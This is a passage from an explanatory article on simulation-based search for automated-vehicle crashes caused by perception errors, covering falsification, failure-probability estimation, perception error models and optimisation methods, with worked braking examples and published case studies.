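# Searching in simulation for driving failures caused by perception errors: falsification, adaptive stress testing and rare-event estimation

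## What does a search for perception-induced failures look for?

An automated vehicle's software steers, accelerates and brakes using a picture of the road that its perception system builds from sensor data. Perception relies heavily on machine learning, so engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for things such as what a pedestrian looks like. Trained perception still makes errors, such as missing a cyclist, placing a car a metre from its true position, or mistaking a road sign for a vehicle. Most of these errors are harmless, but a few lead to a crash even though every component of the vehicle is working as built.

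A perception-induced failure is a violation of a safety requirement, typically a collision, that would not have happened if perception had been correct. Researchers look for these failures in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and they can vary the situation freely. Their methods differ mainly in their goals. For example, falsification searches for any failure, adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure, and importance sampling estimates how often failures happen.

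### From sensor to brake

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) deliver raw data many times a second. Detection picks objects out of the data, and classification gives each one a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links detections of the same object over time and estimates its speed and heading. Prediction estimates where the object will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Each stage works mostly from the output of the stage before it, so an early error can carry through to later stages.

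One such error, from March 2018, has an unusually detailed public record. A Volvo running Uber's developmental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, it classified her from lidar data as an unknown object. The label then alternated between vehicle and unknown, before changing to bicycle, back to unknown, and finally to bicycle again.

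The car had detected something throughout. But the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and without a history it generally predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction placed her in the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system predicted a collision but held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

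The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. By the definition above, this was probably a perception-induced failure. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it continually classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The crash also depended on a prediction stage that discarded her tracking history and a rule that delayed braking.

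The duration of an error matters as much as its kind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, compare a detector that misses an obstacle in one frame with a detector that keeps missing it. The single miss may cause a moment without braking, which the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards, but it can't make up for a persistent miss this way. They therefore describe a hazardous error as a pattern over time, such as the total time the detector misses the obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. A search for crashes therefore has to look for sequences of errors, because one misread image is weak evidence of danger.

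Such failures also occur in privately owned vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one fatal, involving Teslas whose driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone. The agency is concerned that glare and airborne matter can degrade the camera image without the system detecting the problem in time. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

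But a car's outward behaviour often doesn't reveal the cause of a failure. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into closed freeway zones. The software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A car that rolls on past a police officer may have misread the raised hand, or may have read it correctly and planned badly. One could tell these apart by rerunning the same situation with perfect perception to see whether the violation disappears, which is possible in a simulator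 but not on a road.

### Hazards without faults: ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults, meaning random hardware failures and systematic failures such as software bugs. A neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun has no fault in that sense. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards in systems free of such faults. The first example cause it lists is "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment", and ISO notes that the listed causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

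The standard's central term is the triggering condition, a condition of the driving situation that sets off a hazardous reaction even though no component is broken. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it as activating an existing weakness. For a missed pedestrian, the triggering condition includes the pedestrian as well as the rain or unusual appearance that made detection hard. Perception can also report objects that aren't there. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated-driving terms, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

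ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The two hazardous groups call for different work. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and modify the function until their probability is acceptable, while for the unknown ones they need statistical testing to argue that the risk is low enough. A search that finds a new failure moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known one, so developers can fix the failure.

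Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that risk depends not only on the number of hazardous scenarios but also on how often each one occurs and how bad the harm is. A search therefore needs some notion of probability. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as, roughly, shrinking the group of unknown hazardous scenarios. But discovering a thousand failures that no car will ever meet would shrink that group without reducing the risk.

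### A common formulation

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use one notation for methods developed in several fields. The system under test, M, is the driving software, or the part of it being tested for failures. For example, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, test only the part that tracks objects in lidar data and predicts their movement. The environment, E, is the rest of the simulated world. At each time step, the system receives an observation and returns an action, and the environment moves to its next state.

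A disturbance is anything the search may vary, such as rain in a lidar scan, the brightness of an image, the behaviour of another driver, or an error added to a perceived position. Disturbances enter the chain at different points. Simulated rain tests the detector, while an error added directly to a perceived position bypasses the detector and tests how well planning works with incorrect information.

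One run of the simulator takes a whole sequence of disturbances, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T). Since the system and the environment stay fixed, the sequence alone decides what happens, and a function f maps it to the resulting sequence of states, s = f(x). The safety requirement, ψ, separates acceptable runs from failures. An example from the survey is that "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians". A requirement of this form rules out a bad event, so a single run in which the event happens is enough to refute it. Such a run is a counterexample. (Many researchers write ψ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, from which they can also compute by what margin a run passed or failed.)

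The remaining component is the disturbance model, p(x), a probability distribution that describes how likely each sequence is in operation. Engineers build it from expert judgement or data, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a detector misses a given car in one frame out of ten. If the model treats every frame as an independent draw, fifteen misses in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is effectively zero. But if low sun causes the misses, they tend to occur in consecutive frames, and the same gap might occur every clear evening.

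### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues define three tasks on this basis. Falsification is the search for any counterexample, whatever its probability:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

where "∉ ψ" means that the run violates the requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the counterexample to which the disturbance model gives the highest likelihood:

argmax p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often a run fails when the disturbances occur as the model describes:

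P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The expression in braces equals 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over sequences drawn from p(x).

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and only six disturbance sequences are possible.

| Disturbance sequence | p(x) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, no misses | 0.9000 | Stops in time |
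| Light rain, one frame missed | 0.0800 | Stops in time |
| Low sun, vehicle missed for 1.5 seconds | 0.0080 | Collision |
| Spray from a truck, track lost twice | 0.0070 | Collision |
| Thick fog, vehicle detected late | 0.0049 | Collision |
| Snow, fog and glare together, vehicle never detected | 0.0001 | Collision |

Any of the last four rows solves the falsification task. A search guided towards the most violent crash may well return the bottom row, because the car never brakes in it, but that failure is the least worth an engineer's time. The most likely failure is the one in low sun, with a probability of 0.008. The total probability of failure is the sum of the four rows' probabilities, 0.02.

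If engineers fix the low-sun failure completely, they remove the most likely failure, but the car still crashes in 1.2 percent of approaches, which is most of its original 2 percent risk. The most likely failure also doesn't reveal the total failure probability. The second task would have the same answer for a car with only the low-sun failure, even though that car would fail in 0.8 percent of approaches instead of 2 percent.

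The disturbance model affects some tasks more than others. If the same car moves from a desert city to a foggy port, the same rows end in collision, so every counterexample remains valid. But the probabilities of those rows change, so the most likely failure may be a different one and the estimate of P(fail) is out of date. In realistic problems disturbances are usually continuous, so p(x) is a density and any single sequence has probability zero. "Most likely" then means highest density, and the most likely failure can lie in a narrow peak that contributes far less to P(fail) than a broad region of failures with lower density.

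Falsification doesn't use p(x), so it is the easiest task to set up, but also the easiest to satisfy with a worthless result. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn of "false rejection", in which a test fails a vehicle for a crash that no vehicle with its braking and acceleration could have avoided, for example because another car cut across at the last moment. The perceptual equivalent would be failing a vehicle for a crash in fog too dense for any sensor to penetrate. A likelihood term discourages such results to the extent that the disturbance model assigns them low probability.

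### Why ordinary driving shows so little

Li and colleagues consider testing on public roads necessary but ineffective at covering rare incidents in complex situations. Most of the time everything runs normally, and testers cannot control the traffic or arrange a combination such as low sun, a stationary truck and a wet windscreen. When that combination does occur, the test puts people in danger.

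Testing in simulation is safe, but failures can still be rare. A tester who draws disturbances at random from p(x) finds failures only at the rate implied by the model. If one run in a million fails, the first failure takes a million runs to find, on average. Finding failures also gets harder as the product improves, because each repair lowers the failure rate and increases the number of runs needed to find the next failure. Corso and colleagues note that validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare.

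Ten possible disturbances at each of fifty time steps give 10⁵⁰ sequences, which is too many to try. A search is still feasible because runs without a crash carry information. A run in which the car stopped half a metre short of a collision is a better starting point for further search than one in which it stopped twenty metres short. Random sampling doesn't use this difference, but guided searches use it to score runs and concentrate later runs where the scores suggest a failure is more likely.

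### Proofs and attacks

The search methods treat the system as a black box. They feed in disturbances and observe the outcome, and they need no knowledge of the internals. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and considers every possible execution, so it can find a failure if one exists or prove that none does. Sampling cannot prove the absence of failures in a space this large. However, formal verification scales poorly because it must consider every execution. Corso and colleagues judged in 2021 that analysts could verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. Perception is also hard to verify because proving that a detector never misses a pedestrian requires defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

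The two approaches complement each other, and *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that shares three authors with the survey, teaches both. According to Penguin Random House's catalogue entry, the book first covers how to put validation problems into a common form, then falsification and failure probability estimation, and then formal methods for working out which states a system can reach. A black-box search that finds a crash shows that the simulated system can crash, but a search that finds none shows much less. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language companion to the survey lists how much we can conclude from finding no crash as an open question.

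Adversarial attacks resemble the search methods more than proofs do, since they also look for inputs that make perception fail. The terms are easy to confuse as well, because Corso and colleagues call the part of the algorithm that chooses disturbances an "adversary", although it represents weather, traffic and sensor noise. A real attacker acts deliberately, and might compute a sticker pattern that makes a detector overlook a stop sign. Work on attacks usually ignores how likely the pattern is to arise by itself, which is reasonable because the attacker will put it there. In a search for perception-induced failures, the same sticker has a vanishingly small p(x) and ranks far below likelier failures. ISO also treats attacks separately, excluding cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and assigning attacks on vehicle security to ISO/SAE 21434 in its overview of related standards.

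## When does a perception error lead to unsafe driving?

Developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy, such as the share of vehicles it finds in a set of test images, but accuracy alone is weak evidence about crashes. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that a safety argument may contain a claim about the detector, such as that it identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images, and a claim about the vehicle, such as its crash rate per million miles, without showing how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. A missed vehicle may be hazardous if it is close and harmless if it is far away. Salay and colleagues therefore tie each hazardous sequence of errors to a driving situation, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic.

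Even large perception errors often do no harm. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally and enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes that perception places around objects. On average over three repetitions, 3 percent of the drives failed with distortions of up to 10 percent, and 19 percent failed with distortions of up to 50 percent.

The same error rate can also carry different risks in different places. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that overlooks hazards with a fixed small probability, and let it fail in one setting at a time. Failures between intersections added more accident risk than failures at intersections when speeds were above 15 m/s, and less at lower speeds.

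### A braking example

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A stationary obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, perhaps because the vehicle in front has changed lanes. The detector processes 20 frames per second, so the car travels one metre per frame. Suppose a single detection triggers full braking, and the car must always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle.

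If the detector misses the obstacle in the first k frames, the car starts braking k metres later and stops 15 − k metres short of the obstacle. Subtracting the required 2 metres leaves

margin = 13 − k metres

Thirteen misses use up the margin exactly, and the fourteenth violates the requirement. Fourteen frames last 0.7 seconds.

Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in 5 percent of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, so no fleet would ever encounter such a run. If instead each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, while the overall miss rate stays at 5 percent, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or about 1.3 percent (roughly one approach in 80). A test that only counts missed frames would give both detectors the same score.

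The distance at which the obstacle appears changes the result as well:

| Obstacle appears at | Misses in a row that violate the requirement | Probability, independent frames | Probability, persistent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6% |
| 40 m | 14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.3% |
| 60 m | 34 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.15% |

If misses persist from frame to frame, an extra 20 metres of distance lowers the risk of failure only by a factor of about eight. The reduction is much larger if misses are independent between frames, although failure is already extremely improbable in that case.

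In real systems, unlike in the example, the miss rate isn't constant, because detection depends strongly on distance and can change during one approach. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real drive at 10 mph in which a person partly hid a stop sign. The detector's confidence was high at first but then reversed, and its output became inconsistent from frame to frame.

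A single detection also rarely triggers full braking. The car travels another metre during each additional frame that the software waits for confirmation. The one-second hold on braking in Uber's system would add 20 metres here, so the car would violate the requirement even with perfect perception.

### Persistence and timing in simulated traffic

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the persistence of an error affects collisions in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had right of way, and they corrupted the information that perception passed to the control software. In some runs they decided at random in every cycle, about 14.5 milliseconds long, whether to apply the error. In others they decided at random once, at the start, and kept that decision for the whole run. They used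 the same probabilities both ways, so on average the error was present for the same share of the time. Compared with runs without added errors, intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent errors by 3.86.

Information that arrived 0.29 seconds late had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the particular speeds and positions in their scenario. They tested only one intersection and a deliberately simple controller, so the exact figures won't apply to other roads.

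Software that tracks objects over time can bridge short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses then lead to a crash. Losing a track can also cause a crash after detection resumes. In simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of highway-following runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked late.

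Frames can go missing even when the detector makes no mistakes. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) added four vehicles to a simulated scene for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Detection stayed as accurate, but the share of frames that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8 to 23 percent, and a real-time system drops such frames. The tracker then deleted objects that had been absent for over a second. When they reappeared, the tracker had no history for them, so the software predicted their paths poorly and replanned so often that the car stopped indefinitely instead of changing lanes. In a separate test on recorded data, at most two consecutive frames went missing and the predicted paths changed little.

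### Where to introduce the disturbance

A search can introduce disturbances in three ways. It can change individual pixels or lidar points in the raw sensor data. It can simulate a sensor effect, such as rain, fog or dirt on a lens, and vary only a few quantities, such as the rainfall rate. Or it can skip the sensors and the detector, and edit the list of perceived objects that the planner receives.

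| Point of entry | Realism | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The real detector makes the errors, but the altered data may resemble nothing on a road | Highest, with thousands or millions of values to vary | Natural causes, if the search settles on artificial patterns |
| Simulated sensor effects | As good as the model of the rain, fog or dirt | High, because the detector still has to run | Any effect that nobody modelled |
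| List of perceived objects | As good as the choice of errors | Lowest, with no images and no detector | The cause of the error, and any type of error left out of the model |

The first two options need sensor data, which a simulator often has to generate. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that a simulated camera must produce images at the resolution and rate of the real one, and even then the images may not be realistic enough. They cite experiments in which detectors trained on synthetic images did not transfer well to real ones, or those trained on real images to synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues ran a full driving system in the simulator CARLA. Each scenario took almost three minutes, 98 percent of it spent on the simulation itself, so about 60 scenarios would take three hours. Nascimento and colleagues edited the object list instead and completed 18,356 runs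 on a laptop.

Editing the list also lets engineers test a planner against detectors that don't exist yet, but it can't reveal a new triggering condition. If a search finds that 14 consecutive misses cause a crash, engineers still don't know whether low sun, an unusual trailer or anything else would make their detector miss 14 times in a row.

### Perception error models

A perception error model makes the edited list resemble the output of a real system. It is a statistical stand-in for the sensors and the perception software together. It receives the true list of objects around the car, W, and returns a list with typical errors, E:

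PEM(W) ≈ W + E

The errors in a perception error model can include missed objects, false objects, wrong labels and wrong positions. The planner uses the resulting object list as if it came from real perception. Researchers use these models to estimate how often rare failures occur.

The substitution is valid only if this list is all the planner uses from perception, and if the modeled errors have the same distribution as errors on the road, including how long they last. The model's inputs must also include whatever affects the errors. A model that includes distance but not weather spreads the missed detections of a rainy day over all days, which hides the long runs of misses that rain can cause.

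The simplest way to model how long misses last is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If a miss follows a miss with probability a, a gap in detection lasts 1/(1 − a) frames on average. In the braking example a is 0.9, so the average gap is 10 frames, or half a second. If frames were independent, the average would be barely more than one frame. In this model, a gap that has lasted nine frames is no more likely to continue than one that has just begun, which doesn't fit glare that lasts for a whole approach.

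In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used such chains to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car approached a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light, while the chain removed that vehicle from the object list for gaps of varying length. Raising the detection rate to about 75 percent prevented more collisions, but raising it further did not. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. If they were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

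A second experiment shows that this tolerance depends on the situation. The software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it lost the link to earlier detections and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As this probability approached 0.5, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car didn't brake. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, and a test of single images would have found no error. The software had handled frequent interruptions fairly easily with a vehicle straight ahead, where the car needed no prediction to recognise the danger.

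Piazzoni and colleagues set the error rates by hand in 2020. For their 2023 model, they estimated the rates by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes with human-checked object positions. They divided the area around the car into cells, 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they fitted a separate Markov chain for misses and a separate distribution of position errors. Where a cell had little data, they shifted its estimate towards those of neighbouring cells.

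Three models were fitted, one to a front camera alone, one to lidar alone, and one to camera, lidar and radar together, and each was run 500 times per scenario. With the camera model, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs, and within a metre of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6 percent. With the other two models it never came that close. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner didn't predict the collision. These results apply to Apollo's perception software with one set of sensors, and don't show that cameras in general are inadequate.

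The fitted model also has gaps. nuScenes provides true positions only twice a second, so it can't directly show whether a miss lasted one frame or five at 20 frames per second. The model computes errors only for objects that exist, so it never generates false objects. Checking the model fully would require physical tests of whether a real car behaves like the simulated one.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier models of perception error for disturbing each object separately. Real detectors sometimes report one vehicle twice, or misplace a whole group of objects together. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a neural network on the output of three camera-based detectors to reproduce such errors, taking the whole scene into account. They then searched the network's plausible outputs for the most harmful ones, and raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85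 percent. Because they selected the most harmful errors, that figure measures how vulnerable the planner is, not how often it would crash in traffic.

### Attributing a collision to perception or planning

Rerunning the situation with the true object list can show whether a collision was perception-induced. If the collision no longer happens, perception errors were necessary for it, but if it still happens, the other parts of the system are enough to cause it. For example, in 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues found that Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even without perception errors.

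Testers must decide what counts as correct perception in the rerun. A simulator's object list includes objects that no sensor on the car could detect, such as a child hidden behind a parked truck. If testers use the full list, they will attribute some unavoidable collisions to perception errors. Nascimento and colleagues avoid this in their simulator by filtering out objects that are outside the car's field of view or hidden behind other objects.

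Wang and colleagues check each module separately, which takes only one run. For perception, they compare the detected boxes with the true ones and give nearby objects more weight. For prediction, they compare the predicted paths with the true paths, after shifting the true paths by perception's position error so that they don't count that error against prediction. Planning fails the check if the planned path runs into an object's predicted position, and control fails if the car strays too far from the planned path. They attribute a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded its error limit in the last half second.

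Few collisions meet this rule. AVFuzzer, an earlier search tool, produced 98 collisions, of which 9 were due to perception alone and 47 to no single module, typically because several had erred. A second tool, BehAVExplor, produced 265, of which 6 were due to perception alone and 190 to no single module. MoDitector steers its search towards errors in one chosen module, and found about 55 perception-only collisions across four scenarios. When Wang and colleagues reran these with true boxes, 89.2 percent of the collisions no longer happened. In the rest, the later modules still didn't make safe decisions. The figure for planning was 100 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers replaced the faulty plan with immediate braking, which may prevent a collision whatever its cause.

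Checking only the last half second can also identify the wrong module as the cause. Suppose the detector in the braking example misses the obstacle 20 times. The car then brakes for about 1.4 seconds and hits the obstacle at 9 m/s. The detector works perfectly throughout the braking, so the check finds no perception error in the last half second. It may find a planning error instead, because by then every possible path runs into the obstacle. A rerun with perfect perception from the start shows that the missed detections caused the collision, because the car stops 15 metres before the obstacle.

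The cause of some collisions remains ambiguous even after a complete rerun, because more than one change would have prevented them. Piazzoni and colleagues argued in 2020 that only the combination of perception and planning can be adequate, not either one by itself. At 18 m/s, the car in the braking example would have stopped about 7 metres short of the obstacle after the same 14 misses. The violation at 20 m/s is perception-induced by definition, but engineers may find it easier to lower the speed than to improve the detector.

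## How does optimisation-based falsification find a failure?

In the braking example, the car's margin after k missed frames was 13 − k metres. Falsification needs a number like this for every run. A search tool changes the disturbances, reruns the simulation and favours changes that lower the number. Once the number drops below zero, the tool has found a counterexample.

### Turning a requirement into a number

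The number is the run's robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. Researchers usually compute it from a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), the form of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. "The gap is always at least 2 m" becomes

G[0,T] (gap(t) − 2 ≥ 0)

where G stands for "globally", meaning always, and [0,T] is the time window. Since a single bad moment violates an "always" requirement, its robustness is the value at the worst moment:

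ρ = min over t in [0,T] of (gap(t) − 2)

In the braking example the gap is smallest when the car has stopped, so ρ is simply the margin, 13 − k.

Other parts of the language have similar rules. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. A tool can therefore reduce a long requirement to one number, but "and" may have to compare metres with seconds. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can rescale the quantities, but only if they know the range of each one.

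Whether a run counts as a failure can depend on the requirement's time window. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the requirement that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 within the window has a robustness of 0.4 and passes, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, while one that reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark has a robustness of −0.2 and is a counterexample.

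### Why the number is hard to minimise

Suppose the search variables set, for each frame, whether the detector in the braking example misses the obstacle. The first detection triggers full braking, so changes to later frames don't affect robustness. The objective is therefore flat over most of the search space and can't guide the search there.

The robustness can also jump when a single frame changes. If the detector misses frames 1 to 5, detects the obstacle in frame 6 and misses frames 7 to 14, the robustness is 8. Turning frame 6 into a miss joins the two gaps, and the robustness falls to −1. Real detectors cause similar jumps because they report an object only when their confidence passes a threshold, so a slight change in brightness can turn a detection into a miss.

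Some requirements produce a coarse objective whatever the system does. In one standard test problem, a pacemaker must deliver between 8 and 15 beats in ten seconds. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) excludes this problem because its robustness takes only a few values.

Simulations with perception in the loop are also slow. Each run took 25 to 35 seconds in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* (Bernhard, 2024). In one lane-change scenario in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the detailed simulator completed only about 70 runs in six hours. The search also can't use gradient-based methods, because a black-box simulator doesn't provide gradients.

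### How the optimisers choose the next test

Simulated annealing stores only the current disturbance sequence and its robustness. It makes a random change to the sequence and runs the simulator. If robustness falls or stays the same, it moves to the new sequence. If robustness rises, it still moves with probability exp(−β × increase), where β grows during the search. With β = 1 per metre, it accepts a change that raises robustness by 2 metres about 14 percent of the time, and with β = 3 only about 0.25 percent of the time. Accepting worse sequences early on helps it leave local minima, where every small change raises robustness. It can also move freely across regions where robustness is constant. It makes little use of past results, so it suits problems with many local minima only if each run takes little compute.

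Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests. Sorokin and colleagues used populations of 10 to 20 and spread the first tests evenly over the allowed ranges. Their algorithm favours tests with better scores as parents and combines the parents' values, perhaps taking the car's speed mostly from one and the pedestrian's distance mostly from the other. It then changes some values at random, simulates the offspring and selects the next population. According to Corso and colleagues, evolutionary search can work well in very large search spaces but is not guaranteed to converge. It can also handle choices that have no natural order, such as which pedestrian model to use.

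Bayesian optimisation stores every result and fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process. For any untested point, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. Suppose it predicts a robustness of 3 ± 1 metres for test A and 5 ± 4 metres for test B. A rule that subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction and picks the lowest result gets 1 for A and −3 for B, so the search runs B, although A has the lower predicted robustness. Choosing tests this way is worthwhile when each run takes a lot of computing time. But Gaussian processes become impractical with many variables or many results, so the method suits searches over a handful of quantities, such as rain, fog and sun position.

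Surrogate-assisted search also fits a model to past results, but uses it to avoid simulations. In the version that Sorokin and colleagues tested, the model predicts the score of each new candidate. If the prediction is clearly a pass or clearly a failure, the search accepts it without running the simulator. They gave this method and plain evolutionary search the same amount of time, and then confirmed all reported failures in the detailed simulator:

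| Scenario | Time per search | Evolutionary search alone | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 hours | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The figures are average numbers of confirmed failures over six searches, and many of those failures may be similar. A surrogate saves time only if its confident predictions are right. Using one roughly doubled the number of failures found in two scenarios, but in the third the search found fewer failures despite considering more than twice as many candidates.

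Sorokin and colleagues' method, SimFusion, predicts whether a test would have the same pass-or-fail result in a fast simulator as in a detailed one, and uses the fast one when the results would probably match. In the first two scenarios, the fast simulator gives the driving software the true positions of objects instead of lidar data. A search using only this simulator ran almost twice as many tests, but found an average of 17 confirmed failures with the pedestrian and none with the car cutting in. Perfect perception may explain part of that shortfall, but the fast simulator also simplifies the vehicle's physics.

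Many-objective search keeps several scores separate. In the pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues scored both the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed, since passing close by at walking pace is less dangerous than at 50 km/h. The search keeps a test unless another one is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining tests form the Pareto front. This suits systems with several requirements, because progress on one doesn't undo progress on another. Many-objective search can also use a surrogate, as in SAMOTA, a method listed in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024).

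### Compositional falsification

An image makes the search space far larger. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible settings. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid searching all of these pictures by first working out when the classifier's answer matters. Their method has five steps:

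1. Replace the image classifier with a perfect one, and compute the set of starting conditions from which the car is safe, U⁺.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and compute the safe set again, U⁻.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The remainder, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the classifier.
4. Generate pictures that belong to this region, and run the real classifier on them, without the rest of the car, to find ones that it gets wrong.
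5. Simulate the whole system with those pictures. Any run that violates the requirement is a counterexample. If there is none, update the region and repeat.

Suppose the car in the braking example also has a radar that never misses an obstacle within 30 metres. With a perfect camera, the car is safe at speed v if the obstacle appears at least v²/16 + 2 metres ahead. With a camera that always misses, the car starts braking no more than 30 metres from the obstacle, so it is safe only up to about 21 m/s. The region of uncertainty is therefore empty at 20 m/s, and no picture needs testing. At 25 m/s the car needs 41 metres, so the region contains every obstacle that appears at least 41 metres ahead.

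The method saves time because step 4 runs only the classifier, which takes much less computation than simulating a drive. It also identifies the cause of a failure. A counterexample from step 5 starts from conditions that are safe with perfect perception, so the failure is perception-induced by definition.

However, step 2 assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst case. If a changing error does more harm than a constant one, the method can wrongly treat some conditions as safe. In Tempe, for example, the changing labels repeatedly erased the pedestrian's tracking history. Li and colleagues found a related reason for doubt when they tested eight open autopilots, most of which could pass a harder test and still fail an easier one.

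### The braking experiments

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated emergency braking system in a vehicle approaching a stationary car. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relied on a camera and an image classifier. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the starting distance from 0 to 60 metres.

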